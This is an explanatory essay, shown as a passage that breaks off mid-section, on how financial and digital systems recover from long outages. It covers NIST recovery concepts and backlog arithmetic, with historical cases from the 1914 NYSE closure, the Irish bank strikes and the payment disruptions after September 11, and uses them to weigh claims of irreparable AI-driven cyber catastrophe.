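# Recovery from long outages of financial and digital systems, and what it implies for claims of AI-driven cyber catastrophe

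## What outage, restoration and recovery mean

Modern economies depend on systems that move money, goods, fuel and information, and some of these systems have stopped for days or months. Stock exchanges closed in 1914, Irish banks shut during strikes, New York's markets closed after the September 11, 2001 attacks, the NotPetya malware disabled the shipping line Maersk's computers, Colonial Pipeline stopped carrying fuel after a cyberattack, and a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike crashed Windows computers around the world. All of these systems recovered. What determined how long each recovery took, and could such a system fail permanently?

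Some AI researchers argue that an AI-driven cyberattack could do irreparable damage. This argument is hard to assess when terms like "recovery" are not clearly defined. A journalist who writes that a company "recovered in five days" may mean that staff could log in again on the fifth day, or that every customer had received what the company owed them, and these can happen weeks apart.

### Outages, closures and when an outage ends

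An outage is a period in which a system cannot do its normal work, whatever the cause. A closure is an outage that someone chose and could end by decision. A stock exchange whose computers have burned cannot reopen until engineers replace them, but one that its governors closed for fear of a wave of selling can reopen as soon as they change their minds. The length of a closure reflects a judgement about when reopening is safe, so it is weak evidence of how fast anyone could have repaired a broken exchange. An outage can also be partly a closure, since operators sometimes switch off healthy equipment until engineers have inspected the equipment next to it.

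Restoration is the moment the basic service works again, even if slowly or only in part. Full recovery comes when service, data and backlog are all back to where they were before the outage. The backlog is the work that piled up in the meantime, which staff must clear on top of each day's new work.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes technical guidance for federal agencies, makes a similar distinction. Its *Contingency Planning Guide for Federal Information Systems* (2010) defines a "recovery phase" that ends when the system can perform the functions named in the plan, even if only the high-priority parts run or staff do some of the work by hand. A "reconstitution phase" then covers testing and the return to normal operation. *Guide for Cybersecurity Event Recovery* (Bartock, Cichonski and colleagues, 2016) describes recovery as a gradient, with different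 systems repaired to different degrees at any given time.

Service and data can also be lost or recovered separately. A bank may reopen its website within hours but find that the last afternoon's transfers are missing from its records. Or its records may be safe on a tape in a vault while it has no working machine to load them onto.

### How planners state what they can bear

NIST starts with the maximum tolerable downtime, which is the longest total disruption to a process that the person responsible for it will accept after considering all the consequences. For essential federal functions, this limit is 12 hours or less. NIST also defines two narrower targets under this limit.

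The recovery time objective is the longest outage an organisation plans to tolerate before restoration. NIST defines it as the longest a single system resource can stay unavailable before the effect on other resources and on the tolerable downtime becomes unacceptable. It must normally be shorter than the tolerable downtime, because interrupted work still has to be processed after the system is restored. If an office can manage for 24 hours without its payroll process, and catching up takes 6 hours, the payroll system has to be back within 18 hours.

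The recovery point objective is how much recent data, measured in time, an organisation accepts losing. If an office copies its files every midnight and its server fails at five in the afternoon, it loses 17 hours of work, however quickly a new server arrives. To lose no more than an hour of work, it has to copy its files at least every hour.

Both are plans, so a repair can take longer than a four-hour target. NIST weighs the higher cost of faster recovery against the higher cost of a longer disruption. It suggests tape backups for systems whose failure would do little harm and continuously mirrored systems for critical ones. US financial regulators have set their own recovery targets for firms at the centre of the markets.

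A mirror copies everything, including deletions, so it does not protect data from an attacker who deletes it. Protection against an attacker requires an independent backup, meaning a copy out of reach of whatever failure or attacker destroys the original. NIST's 2010 advice on choosing a storage site begins with distance, so that one disaster does not strike both places, but distance does not stop an attacker who has the administrator's password for both sites.

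### What "irrecoverable" can mean

"Irrecoverable" means never restored. The word can describe data, an organisation, or a function that a society depends on, so it needs to be clear which one is meant. The cases below are invented.

A dental clinic keeps ten years of X-rays on one server and copies them each night to another server on the same network. A wiper, malicious software that destroys data and leaves no real way to get it back, reaches both. The X-rays cannot be recovered, but the dentists open the next morning and take new ones.

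A parcel company loses its order records, cannot invoice anyone for two months and runs out of cash. Its creditors sell the vans. Nobody restores the company, but parcels keep arriving because rival carriers take over its routes.

If a country's banks lost the network through which they pay one another and nobody ever rebuilt it, that alone would not make payment irrecoverable. The banks might send paper by courier, join a neighbouring country's network or build a new one. The function is irrecoverable only if every substitute also fails and people never regain a way of paying one another at a distance.

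Evidence that attackers can erase data or bankrupt firms is therefore not enough to show that a society could lose a function for good. Anyone making that claim must also explain why nobody could find another way to perform the function. Part of the explanation might be a common-mode failure, in which one cause disables many supposedly separate systems at once, including the substitutes. Anyone who estimates the probability of such a loss also has to choose a reference class, the set of past cases from which to draw the estimate. The estimate deserves trust only to the extent that its author is well calibrated, meaning that events the author calls 10 percent likely happen about one time in ten.

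A temporary outage can do permanent harm. A patient might die, for example, because a hospital loses access to its records for a week. Someone who calls an attack catastrophic may be thinking of such deaths, and may be right, even if every computer is working again a month later.

### The stages of a recovery

Recovery from a cyberattack begins with containing the cause. NIST's *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (2025) gives examples such as quarantining malicious software or moving an infected computer to an isolated network. Responders then delete the software, disable the stolen accounts and close the flaws that let the attacker in. After an accident this stage can be short, since a supplier can withdraw a faulty update as soon as someone identifies it. The machines that already installed the update still need repair.

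Bartock and colleagues advise against starting to rebuild until investigators have a basic idea of what the attacker wants and high confidence about how the attacker keeps access. Otherwise, a team may restore a server on which a stolen password still works. Visible repairs can also alert an attacker who thought the intrusion was still secret, prompting a change of methods. Bartock and colleagues acknowledge that victims of ransomware, software that encrypts data so that criminals can demand payment for the key, may face a deadline and have to act on partial knowledge.

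Next, staff rebuild the systems that others rely on to establish trust. In most large organisations these include the identity directory, the central record of users, computers and permissions. Without it, a repaired file server cannot verify who is requesting a file. Bartock and colleagues note that teams frequently have to recover the identity server before files or messaging, and recommend re-establishing trust from the infrastructure up to the applications. Rushing this step is also dangerous, because an attacker who still controls an account that manages the directory keeps control of whatever depends on it. NIST's 2025 guidance gives redeploying the main authentication platform as an example of a procedure that organisations should document in advance.

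The organisation then restores its data and machines. On each machine, the operating system has to work before anyone installs the application and loads its data. Backups must be checked for corruption and traces of the attacker before they are used. Bartock and colleagues describe a hypothetical ransomware attack on an organisation that refuses to pay. Its team first lists every backup and tests whether the ransomware has reached it, then sets a goal for the percentage of affected computers to restore in each 12-hour period. Meanwhile, some employees get substitute computers that can do the minimum their jobs require. According to NIST's 2025 guidance, an organisation may have to replace the hardware of every compromised system if the intruder is very skilled and some of their methods remain unknown.

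Technicians then look for remaining traces of the attack, test whether the data are complete up to the last backup, and ask the people who use each system whether it works as it should. Some organisations run the old and new systems side by side until they are confident in the new one. Responders should use criteria to decide when to declare the recovery over. Bartock and colleagues acknowledge that these criteria will often require less than full recovery, which is frequently impractical in a reasonable time. A team might stop before examining every stored copy of its machines and rely on automatic detection to catch any infected ones later.

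The last task is clearing the backlog, which may be the longest part for customers. The 2010 guide's phases include no separate step for this, but the time needed for reprocessing counts toward the tolerable downtime.

These stages overlap in practice. Investigators often keep looking for the original cause while others rebuild, and teams sometimes have to take a repaired system offline again to work on another.

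### Why the slowest chain sets the total

Some of this work can happen at the same time, and some cannot start until other work has finished. Suppose an insurance company needs two days to contain an attack and three to rebuild its identity directory. One team then spends four days restoring the claims database while another spends six repairing laptops. After a final day of checks, the company is back in 2 + 3 + 6 + 1 = 12 days.

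Project planners call the longest chain of dependent steps the critical path, and only work on that chain shortens the total time. If the database team works twice as fast, the company still takes 12 days to come back, because everyone is waiting for laptops. If the laptop team works twice as fast, it finishes in three days instead of six, but the total falls only from 12 days to 10, because everyone is then waiting for the database.

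Real outages are difficult to recover from because systems may have dependencies nobody wrote down. A factory's production software may need the identity directory, order data, recipes, quality records and a network connection, and if any one of these is missing, the restored application may be unable to produce anything valid. *From Backup Restoration to Minimum Viable Factory Recovery* (2026), a paper on ransomware in manufacturing, uses the term "dependency blindness" for planning each system as if it stood alone. Some dependencies involve people. Bartock and colleagues give the example of a person who mails the result from one system to a colleague, who types it into another.

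### Three formulas and a worked example

Simple arithmetic gives a rough length for the steps that usually take longest.

- Machine repair time in days = machines × hours per machine ÷ staff hours per day
- Data restoration time = volume of data ÷ restore speed
- Backlog time = backlog ÷ spare capacity, where spare capacity = capacity − new arrivals

If an organisation has 10,000 broken computers and each needs half an hour of a technician's time, the repairs require 5,000 hours of work. With 1,000 staff hours available each day, they take 5 days.

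The organisation normally handles 100 jobs a day, and jobs keep arriving at that rate while it is down. The backlog after a complete outage is the arrival rate multiplied by the length of the outage, so a five-day outage leaves 500 jobs. *Analytical Model for Capacity and Degradation in Distributed Systems*, a paper by Salesforce engineers, starts from the same calculation. If the organisation can handle 110 jobs a day after restoration, 100 of those will be new arrivals and 10 will come from the backlog, which takes 50 days to clear. If it can handle 150 a day, the backlog takes 10 days to clear. Restoration comes on day 5 in both cases, but full recovery comes on day 55 in the first and day 15 in the second.

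In this example, spare capacity matters more than the repair. Each day of outage adds ten days of catching up at the lower capacity and two at the higher. Doubling the technicians' hours would cut the outage to two and a half days and the longer catch-up to 25 days. A manual fallback, which means doing the system's work by hand or by another route while it is down, also reduces the backlog. If clerks with paper forms managed 40 jobs a day, 300 would be waiting instead of 500, and the slower organisation would need 30 days to clear them. NIST regards manual processing as typically acceptable only for short disruptions.

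The formulas give optimistic estimates. Dividing by staff hours assumes that every technician can reach a broken machine and that every repair works the first time. The speed of data restoration is limited by the slowest part of the route, whether disk, network or decryption. At 2 terabytes an hour, restoring 300 terabytes takes just over six days. If repairs and data restoration run in parallel, the longer of the two determines the length of the outage, and adding them together overstates it.

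InfoQ's *The Mathematics of Backlogs*, an article for software engineers, lists other problems that can make a backlog take longer to clear, and they apply equally well to people processing forms. Old work can take longer than new work because the information attached to it is out of date. If the organisation works through its backlog at 70 percent of the expected rate, 10 days become about 14. An organisation can also work only as fast as its slowest stage. If it could process 150 jobs a day but the one desk that approves them could manage only 105, spare capacity would be 5 jobs a day and the backlog would last 100 days.

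People and programs that get no response send their requests again, which slows recovery. The InfoQ article describes an order-processing system whose payment service failed for about eight minutes. When the service came back, programs that were still retrying pushed arrivals to two and a half times the normal rate, and the queue kept growing for another 40 minutes even though every component was healthy.

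If capacity only equals arrivals, the backlog never clears. This is the one place where the arithmetic gives "never", and it is a much weaker "never" than the one in the claim about AI, because people can add capacity or discard old work. Discarding is often sensible. AWS's *Avoiding insurmountable queue backlogs*, which draws on the experience of Amazon's cloud-computing business, points out that work that waits too long may be finished too late to be of any use. But discarding work turns some of the delay into permanent loss, and customers whose jobs the organisation dropped have no reason to call that recovery.

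## Closures by decision in 1914 and in the Irish bank strikes

Some long financial outages were deliberate closures, not equipment failures. The New York Stock Exchange stopped trading for more than four months in 1914. Most of Ireland's banks shut for three months in 1966 and for more than six in 1970. These closures are good evidence of how people manage without a system they normally rely on, but they offer little evidence about repair.

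### Why New York closed

In July 1914 the dollar was on the gold standard, so banks exchanged dollars for a fixed amount of gold. European investors owned large amounts of American shares and bonds, and as war approached some of them began to sell. A seller could exchange a cheque drawn on a New York bank for gold and ship it home. American banks held gold for only a fraction of what they owed, so enough selling could have forced them to stop paying out, as they had in the panic of 1907.

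The exchange rate showed how strong the incentive was to ship gold to London. The gold value of a British pound was about $4.87. Silber (2003), in *Birth of the Federal Reserve*, explains that once a pound cost more than about $4.88, it was cheaper to pay a debt in London by shipping gold than by buying pounds. On July 31 a pound cost $4.98. A few days later dealers were quoting more than $6, though almost nobody was trading.

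Exchanges abroad had been closing all week. London shut on the morning of July 31, which left New York as the only large market where anyone could still sell. The New York exchange's average of 50 stocks had fallen about 8 percent the day before. Noble, the exchange's president, recalls in *The New York Stock Exchange in the Crisis of 1914* (1915) that brokers came in that morning with orders from all over the world to sell at ruinous prices. The governing committee met at 9:45, with 36 of its 42 members present. A large majority voted to close until further notice, and the meeting finished four minutes before trading was due to start at ten.

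### Who decided, and why it lasted so long

Noble insisted that the exchange closed itself, without outside help or pressure. Silber disputes this, citing the 1931 autobiography of William McAdoo, who was Treasury Secretary in 1914. According to McAdoo, the banker J. P. Morgan Jr. gave the governors a message from the Treasury at 9:30 that morning, suggesting that they close. Both witnesses had an interest in the story, since Noble used his version to argue against government control of the exchange and McAdoo was describing his own part in a crisis that had ended well. Both may be largely right. By Noble's account, brokerage firms had spent the previous evening urging the exchange to close, so the Treasury's message would have reached a committee already inclined to do so.

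Silber also doubts that prices would have collapsed. The Consolidated Stock Exchange, a smaller New York market that dealt in many of the same shares, opened as usual at 9:30 and traded for half an hour. Of the six stocks that changed hands, two rose, two fell and two were unchanged. However, only a few hundred shares of each traded, and Silber concedes that European sellers probably would not have sent their orders there. The session is therefore weak evidence of how heavy foreign selling would have affected prices.

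Silber's case about the length of the closure is stronger. By the end of August, prices in an unofficial street market were close to those of July 30, so fear of a crash does not easily explain why the exchange stayed shut until December. Silber attributes the long closure to the launch of the Federal Reserve. Congress had created this central banking system in December 1913, but its 12 regional banks had not yet opened, and the law required them to hold gold worth 40 percent of the notes they issued. Benjamin Strong, who became head of the New York bank in October, wanted to hold far more gold than that and pressed for delay. McAdoo opened the regional banks anyway, on November 16, and in Silber's account kept the exchange shut to guard against losing gold during the launch. Silber later told Sternbusiness, a magazine of New York University's business school, that McAdoo closed the exchange,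 and compared the closure to a tourniquet. The 2003 paper claims only that McAdoo encouraged the closure.

Noble's book doesn't mention protecting the Federal Reserve, but it also attributes the closure to the loss of gold. It compares closing the exchange to shutting the paying teller's window during a bank run to gain time. An adviser whom the exchange trusted said that reopening depended on American exports catching up with American debts to Europe. Around November 12 the pound fell below $4.90 and stayed there. By then, shipping gold was worthwhile only above that price. The Reserve Banks opened four days later, and the exchange began to reopen before the end of the month. These events were too close together for their dates to show whether the exchange was waiting for the gold drain to stop or for the new banks to open. Under either explanation, the length of the closure was a policy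 choice about gold.

In early August Congress also greatly enlarged a scheme that let banks issue emergency notes against their own assets, which gave Americans something other than gold to withdraw. Banks used less than $400 million of the more than $1 billion available. Silber gives these notes most of the credit for preventing a panic and says the closure only helped.

The governors also suspended deliveries of about $100 million of shares sold on July 30, which buyers had not yet paid for, so that nobody would go bankrupt by having to pay at once. The exchange's clearing staff then worked through the trades with the firms, which settled voluntarily. By September 22 they had completed all the trades that went through the clearing house, except those of a few firms in receivership. The backlog was easier to clear because almost no new trades were being added to it. Noble also credits New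 York's daily settlement of trades. European exchanges settled every two weeks, so they had many more days of old contracts to untangle before they could reopen.

### The New Street market

Within days, people were trading shares on New Street, behind the exchange. One member of the committee running the closed exchange joked that the outside market seemed to consist of "four boys and a dog". It soon grew into a good-sized crowd that met from ten until three, the exchange's usual hours.

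The committee tried to contain trading on New Street because brokers had borrowed from banks against shares, and if the accepted price of those shares fell, the banks would demand more security or call in the loans. The committee therefore asked lenders to keep valuing shares at their July 30 closing prices, and any lower price in a newspaper threatened this arrangement. It barred members from trading on New Street and from processing trades for those who did. It also persuaded the leading newspapers not to print New Street prices regularly, but the *Morning Telegraph*, which mostly covered theatre and horse racing, printed them anyway.

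The committee itself read the *Telegraph* and kept the paper's price tables in its records. In *What Happened to Liquidity When World War I Shut the NYSE?*, Silber (2003) used these tables to measure how well the street market worked, with a sample of 71 stocks over 28 days between August 25 and October 26. The usual measure of a market's quality is the spread, the gap between dealers' buying and selling prices. The average spread was 2.47 percent on New Street, against 1.34 percent on the exchange just before it closed. Prices were close to their July 30 level in late August, about 2.5 percent below it in September, and nearly 9 percent below it in late October, when the war news was bad. Silber found nothing like the discounts of 30 or 40 percent that the *Wall Street Journal* described when it likened New Street to a place where refugees sold shares.

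The exchange had set up its own substitute on August 12. Members could send orders to its clearing house, whose clerks matched buyers with sellers, but nobody could trade below the July 30 price. When the true price was lower, sellers found no buyers. Silber calculates that New Street was the better place for both buyers and sellers about 63 percent of the time.

The street market was still tiny, with about 35 brokers. The *New York Times* estimated that they traded 8,000 to 12,000 shares a day in the autumn, which is 3 to 5 percent of those stocks' earlier volume on the exchange. The *Telegraph* printed quotations but not the number of shares a dealer would take at those prices, so the spreads describe small trades better than large ones. A family could sell a few dozen shares there, but an insurance company probably could not sell a large holding.

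The New Street market's small size is part of why the authorities tolerated it. Dealers took only cash and there was no clearing system, which made the market hard for Europeans to use. Americans could raise money there without sending much gold abroad. Noble concluded that the market had done more good than harm, because a complete ban on selling might have caused the explosion that the closure was meant to prevent.

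### Reopening in stages

The committee relaxed its rules in steps, starting where it expected the least selling from Europe. In September it let dealers place bonds with private customers under supervision. On November 16 the market for unlisted shares, few of which Europeans owned, resumed without restrictions. Bond trading returned to the exchange's floor on November 28, with minimum prices. On December 12 the committee admitted a list of stocks that were not widely held abroad, with minimum prices averaging two or three points below the last closing prices. The remaining stocks still traded through the clearing house, and by December 14 its clerks could not keep up with the orders. The committee moved every stock to the floor the next day.

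Prices on New Street had recovered to their July level during the autumn as exports grew, and the market was rising at the full reopening. The reopening went so smoothly that newspaper critics said the fear of European selling had been an obsession. The minimum prices stayed until April 1, 1915, in case of bad news from the war.

Some losses were permanent. Many brokerage firms cut wages or dismissed clerks, and a relief committee received more than 1,700 applications for work. The committee found permanent jobs for about 700 people, and former employers took back 490. But few firms failed. Silber cites a count of three during the period, compared with 33 in the panic of 1873, when the exchange closed for ten days.

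### Ireland without its banks

Ordinary households could ignore a closed stock exchange, but the Irish bank closures affected wages and shopping. Lennard, Kenny and Horgan (2026), in *Banks and the Economy*, count 829 of the country's 836 commercial bank branches shut in 1966. Junior staff went on strike over pay, and the banks responded by closing completely and trying to lay off everyone else. They shut on May 5 and reopened on August 5. The 1970 dispute was the longest. Krueger (2018), in *Money and Credit*, dates the closure from May 1. The two sides settled in mid-October, but the banks did not reopen until November 17. In 1976 the banks closed from June 28 to September 6, according to the encyclopedia article *Irish bank strikes (1966–1976)*.

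A cheque is an instruction to a bank to pay someone, and the recipient normally has the money within days of depositing it. While the banks were shut, people went on writing cheques, but recipients had to hold them. Each cheque became a loan of unknown length from the person who accepted it, so the recipient had to judge whether the writer could be relied on to pay.

Publicans were well placed to do this. *The cheque republic* (Norman and Zimmerman, 2016) quotes one near Dublin who held thousands of pounds in cheques without worrying, because he dealt only with his regulars. He thought the arrangement had kept a few local factories going. Shops and pubs took in cash every day and had no bank to put it in, while factories needed cash every week for wages. The shops gave their cash to the factories in exchange for cheques, and the factories paid their workers, who spent the cash in the shops.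 Krueger points out that cheques therefore both replaced cash in some payments and kept the remaining cash moving.

The system was clumsy. In 1966 the food company Batchelors had five employees travelling the country full-time to cash cheques. Coins for gas meters sold for more than their face value. By late June people had used up their cheque books and were writing cheques on notepaper. The Irish Times reported three weeks into the 1970 closure that ready cash was draining out of the country (reprinted as *May 19th 1970*).

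The Irish were also never entirely without banks. The banks that closed in 1970 held about 60 percent of deposits. A few others, mostly in Dublin, stayed open, and their deposits grew by 70 percent. Shops also accepted British pounds, which were worth the same as Irish ones, and the amount in circulation rose from about £5 million to about £40 million. People also had warning. In 1966 the staff gave two weeks' notice, and customers withdrew an extra £10 million on the last day.

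A customer's good reputation was no help in business that depended on documents. Many deeds and share certificates were in the closed banks' vaults, which blocked property sales and held up trading on the Dublin stock exchange. The register of Irish holders of some British government bonds was locked in the Bank of Ireland, so investors stopped receiving their interest. Norman and Zimmerman quote one investor who faced a court summons over unpaid property taxes as a result. British officials considered having their embassy in Dublin pay people who produced their certificates, but without the register they could not be sure who owned the bonds.

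### What the closures cost

Lennard and colleagues argue that economic survival is a low standard for a country that had been growing quickly, though popular accounts treat the strikes as proof that an economy can do without banks. Ireland's output had grown by about 4 percent a year from 1961 to 1965. In 1966 it grew by 0.8 percent, although the finance ministry had forecast 3.8 percent and an independent research institute 3.5 percent. The economy shrank by 0.7 percent in the second quarter and recovered in the third, which suggests that people learned to cope. Investment was especially weak, falling by 3 percent when the ministry had expected it to rise by about 6 percent.

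An earlier version, Lennard, Kenny and Horgan (2023), in *Banks and the Economy*, put the shortfall at 6 percent using the synthetic control method, which estimates what would have happened without an event by combining data from comparable places that did not have it. The 2026 revision drops that figure and relies on the forecasts, which imply a shortfall of about three percentage points. Part of that gap may have other causes. Ireland lost more working days to strikes in 1966 than in any year since 1937, and the ministry's forecast had assumed no widespread industrial unrest. A 47-day strike by British seamen also overlapped with the closure, although Irish exports did better than the ministry had forecast.

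The evidence for 1970 is less clear, partly because a cement strike held back construction in the same year. The best-known study, by the economist Antoin Murphy in 1978, looked at retail sales. Krueger reports that it found significant falls in only two of seven months, while Lennard and colleagues say it showed that sales fell significantly below their expected level during the strikes. A modest dip concentrated in a few months would fit both descriptions.

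Retail sales also don't reflect much of the cost. In a survey by Ireland's central bank, 60 percent of firms said they had moved staff off their normal work to deal with payments. A builder with 10 employees told a reporter that the firm would have had 30 without the strike, and that finding cash for wages took from Wednesday to Friday every week.

### How long it could have gone on

Krueger argues that the 1970 arrangement could not have lasted much longer, because cheques piled up while people's savings stayed the same. Everyone who had written cheques would have to honour them when the banks reopened. A person was safe only if

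(1 − f) × R + D + C + O ≥ W

where R is the value of cheques received, f the share of them that bounce, D the person's bank deposits, C their cash, O the overdraft the bank will allow, and W the value of cheques written.

Suppose that while the banks are closed, a shop receives £2,000 of cheques a month and writes £2,000 of its own. It has £500 in the bank, no spare cash and no overdraft, and 5 percent of the cheques it holds will bounce. After one month it can raise £2,400 against the £2,000 it owes. After five months it can raise exactly the £10,000 it owes, and after six it is £100 short, even though its monthly trade has not changed.

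The obvious defence is to write fewer cheques than one receives, but the whole country cannot do this at once, because every cheque one person writes is received by someone else. If everyone tries, everyone buys less and so receives fewer cheques. Krueger expects spending to spiral downwards from there. Ireland did not reach that point, so this part of the argument is a prediction, but there were signs of it. In the central bank's survey, about 60 percent of retailers said that in a much longer closure they would have kept taking cheques only for a limited time, or that they were unsure how far they would have done so. By 1976 memories of bounced cheques had made people warier, and one publican put up a banner refusing to cash cheques until the banks served alcohol.

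### Clearing the cheques

After the three-month closure in 1966, the banks returned to normal service within five days of reopening, though *The Economist* thought that sorting the cheques might take staff up to four weeks of overtime. The backlog in 1970 was far larger. Norman and Zimmerman estimate it at ten million cheques worth more than £3,000 million. Krueger cites a central bank figure that was evidently meant to be £5,000 million, nearly three times the country's annual output. The banks reopened in November but did not finish processing the cheques and return to normal hours until February 1971. Since they had already been working short hours before they closed in May, customers went without normal banking for almost a year.

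Full recovery also depended on the banks' decision to lend the difference to the many customers who had written more cheques than they could cover. Lending to the private sector rose by about 21 percent between February 1970 and April 1971. The central bank thought the banks had little choice, because refusing would have disrupted the economy. Most firms still had more bad debts than usual, and in February 1971 the police were reportedly investigating 750 cases of fraud, ten times the normal number. Krueger describes an abnormally high level of bankruptcies, while Reason, an American magazine, reports few insolvencies, the largest being a transport company already in trouble.

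### Would substitutes work as well today?

The Irish substitutes worked because the banks' records were intact, people knew whom they could trust, and everyone expected the closure to end, though nobody knew when. According to the central bank's survey, a substantial proportion of retailers would have refused cheques if they had known in May that the banks would stay shut for six months. But they did know that the banks were solvent and that every account would still be there when the banks reopened. A shopkeeper who feared that the accounts had disappeared would have had little reason to take a cheque.

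A cyberattack could create that fear. It would also come without two weeks' notice, so nobody could stock up on cash. Cheques are now rare in many countries, and a shop that sells to strangers checks the customer's card online instead of relying on personal acquaintance. The Irish could fall back on British cash and on banks whose staff were not on strike, but many banks today share software and suppliers, so one failure could reach several of them. Lennard and colleagues give a more limited modern example, a computer failure in 2012 that disrupted three British and Irish banks for several weeks. One of them, Ulster Bank, was among those that closed in 1966.

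In other ways a digital economy is better prepared. The bond register in Dublin was a paper record in a single building, whereas an electronic register can have an independent backup that staff open elsewhere. Many people have accounts at more than one bank and can open another without visiting a branch. Large card networks handle far more than ten million payments in a normal day, so a modern processor could quickly handle the cheques that took Irish clerks three months. Firms that owe one another money could use ordinary software to cancel out their debts while the banks were down, which would slow the build-up that worried Krueger. All of this requires working computers and at least one copy of the records that the attacker has not reached.

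## Reopening markets and payments after September 11, 2001

American stock markets closed on Tuesday, September 11, 2001, and reopened the following Monday. As in 1914, officials and market leaders chose the reopening date, but this time much of the equipment that traders depended on was out of order. A second outage, which few people outside finance noticed, delayed payments between banks. It could have done more damage than the closed exchange, and the central bank had a remedy for part of it.

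### Why the stock market stayed shut

The World Trade Center stood in New York's financial district, and about three-quarters of the civilians who died there worked in finance. *Potential Terrorist Attacks* (2003), by the US Congress's audit agency, GAO, found no damage to the New York Stock Exchange. English's *The Federal Reserve's Response to the September 11 Terrorist Attacks* describes the exchange's building as damaged, but GAO's staff interviewed the exchanges soon after the attacks and named only one securities exchange, the smaller American Stock Exchange, as disabled. The New York Stock Exchange's problem was that it had lost many of its connections to the brokers who sent it orders.

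At about five that afternoon a 46-storey tower, 7 World Trade Center, collapsed into a neighbouring building where the telephone company Verizon ran a major switching centre. Debris cut cables, and water from broken mains flooded the basement and shorted more cables. About 34,000 businesses and homes lost service. Verizon had to restore about 4.4 million data circuits, more than half of which only passed through the building. The electricity company Con Edison lost three substations and more than 33 miles of cable.

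Repair crews improvised, with Verizon running new cables over the ground and up the side of its building to the fifth and eighth floors, and Con Edison laying power lines in the streets under plastic covers. But officials ordered Verizon's staff out of the building several times, and another telephone company, WorldCom, needed about two days to get clearance to enter the area. Firms with computer centres nearby could not switch them on until the dust had cleared.

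Many firms thought they had protected themselves by buying lines from two telephone companies, then learned that both companies' lines ran through the same Verizon building. Others had checked the routes when they bought the service, but the companies had since moved the lines without telling them. The loss of that building cut connections that were meant to be independent, which is known as a common-mode failure.

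Brokers had also lost their offices. Seven of the ten largest brokerage firms by capital had substantial operations in the World Trade Center or the complex across the street. One took over an entire hotel in midtown Manhattan and turned its rooms into offices. Some firms had paid suppliers for emergency space but found it overbooked because so many customers needed it at once. Stewart (2002), the chief operating officer of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, explained in *Challenges to the Payments System Following September 11* that each firm had expected to be the only one in trouble, so nobody had tested the links between different firms' backup sites.

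By Friday, September 14, only brokers accounting for about 60 percent of the market's usual orders could trade normally. The exchange could have opened for them, but regulators and market leaders decided to wait. With so many firms missing, there might not have been enough buyers and sellers to keep trading orderly. Many small investors used only one broker and could have been locked out while others sold. Repaired lines were still failing at random, and opening only to close again would have hurt confidence. The chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) also did not want to send 10,000 to 15,000 workers into an area where rescuers were still searching for survivors.

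Firms spent the weekend testing their connections, and on Monday, September 17, the markets handled record volumes without significant technical problems. Traders from the American Stock Exchange worked on other exchanges' floors until their own building was usable again on October 1.

The closure lasted four trading days, partly by choice. According to Lacker's *Payment System Disruptions and the Federal Reserve Following September 11, 2001* (2003), the New York exchange's chairman had promised on Wednesday to reopen no later than Monday, so everyone was working towards a date. It also took time to reconnect customers to the exchange, which still worked. The exchange had no backup trading floor, and officials told GAO that the markets would probably have stayed shut longer if the attacks had damaged the main exchanges or the organisations that process their trades.

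### How one bank's fault spreads

Settlement is when the buyer in a trade receives the security and the seller receives the money. To settle on time, a bank needs liquidity, meaning money it can pay out immediately. A bank that owns far more than it owes can still run short of liquidity on a given day.

American banks make large payments to one another over Fedwire, which the Federal Reserve runs. Each payment immediately and permanently moves money between the banks' accounts at the Federal Reserve. Those accounts paid no interest in 2001, so banks kept little in them. In August 2001, banks sent more than $1.6 trillion a day over Fedwire from accounts holding about $15 billion (McAndrews and Potter, 2002, *Liquidity Effects of the Events of September 11, 2001*). Each dollar moved more than 100 times a day on average, because banks used the money coming in to make their own payments.

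McAndrews and Potter, economists at the New York Fed, illustrate the danger with three banks. Bank A starts the day with $50, Bank B with $50 and Bank C with nothing. A owes B $50, B owes C $75, and C owes A $50. Normally A pays B, then B pays C, then C pays A. Together they make $175 of payments with $100, and A finishes with $50 and B and C with $25 each.

Now suppose Bank B's computers can receive payments but not send them. A pays B, which then holds all $100. C is waiting for payment from B, and A is waiting for payment from C. C is owed more than it owes, but it can't pay A because it has no money.

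If the central bank lends C $50, C can pay A. C needs the loan until technicians repair B's computers. B then pays C the $75, and C repays the loan and keeps $25. Apart from the interest, every bank ends up with the money it would have had without the outage.

### The Bank of New York

In September 2001 the Bank of New York was in the same position as Bank B. It was one of two banks that settled trades in US government debt for dealers. According to IPE, a magazine for pension investors, it cleared more than half of the market in Treasury bills, the government's short-term debt. After the attacks it had to evacuate more than 8,300 staff and four sites, including its main telecommunications data centre.

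Mayer (2002), writing in *Institutional Investor*, criticised the bank for putting its main and secondary processing centres within a few hundred yards of each other. GAO, however, reported that the bank had backup sites several miles away for some critical work, though only blocks away for other critical work. JP Morgan Chase, the other settling bank, also operated a few blocks from the towers, but it had been moving some of its business to Tampa, Florida, and was able to resume from there.

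The Bank of New York spread its staff among sites in New Jersey and New York State. Guerra's *Bank of New York Hit With Outages* reports that the bank bought 800 mobile phones so that employees could reach customers. A bank executive told Guerra that it might have been settling some trades without customers being able to see it. According to Time, the bank predicted on Wednesday that its communications would be working within hours, but they were still not working at the end of the day.

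Money kept arriving in the bank's account at the Federal Reserve, including more than $31 billion by September 12 for the Government Securities Clearing Corporation, which processes trades between dealers. The bank could not pass that money on. It reconnected to the corporation on Friday, September 14. Lacker cites a press report that the bank's overdue payments reached $100 billion at one point. Most of its systems were working by Monday, September 17, though with a huge backlog, and its cash machines came back on the evening of September 19.

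### How other banks reacted

The number of Fedwire payments fell from about 436,000 on September 10 to 249,000 on September 11, and their value fell from $1.59 trillion to $1.22 trillion. More than a third of the money sent on September 11 moved after 6:30 p.m., when Fedwire normally closes. The value recovered the next day, but the average dollar still moved about two hours later than usual in the days that followed.

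McAndrews and Potter wanted to know whether banks had also changed how they responded to one another. They estimated this relationship:

payments sent = a + b × payments received

*a* is what a bank would send regardless of what came in, and *b* measures how strongly its payments respond to incoming money. The data covered 20 large banks, which accounted for more than 60 percent of Fedwire's volume. For each minute of the day, the economists compared a bank's payments with its receipts over the previous 15 minutes, allowing for its opening balance and for what it had already sent and received. They used 107 other days, mostly from before the attacks, as a benchmark.

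On the benchmark days *b* was 0.77. It fell to 0.23 on September 11, rose to 0.36 the next day and fell to 0.20 on September 13. It rose to 0.60 on Friday, September 14, and to 1.19 on Monday, September 17, when banks had a backlog of payments to send and plenty of cheap money to fund them. Controlling for the usual afternoon rush lowered all the estimates but left the same pattern.

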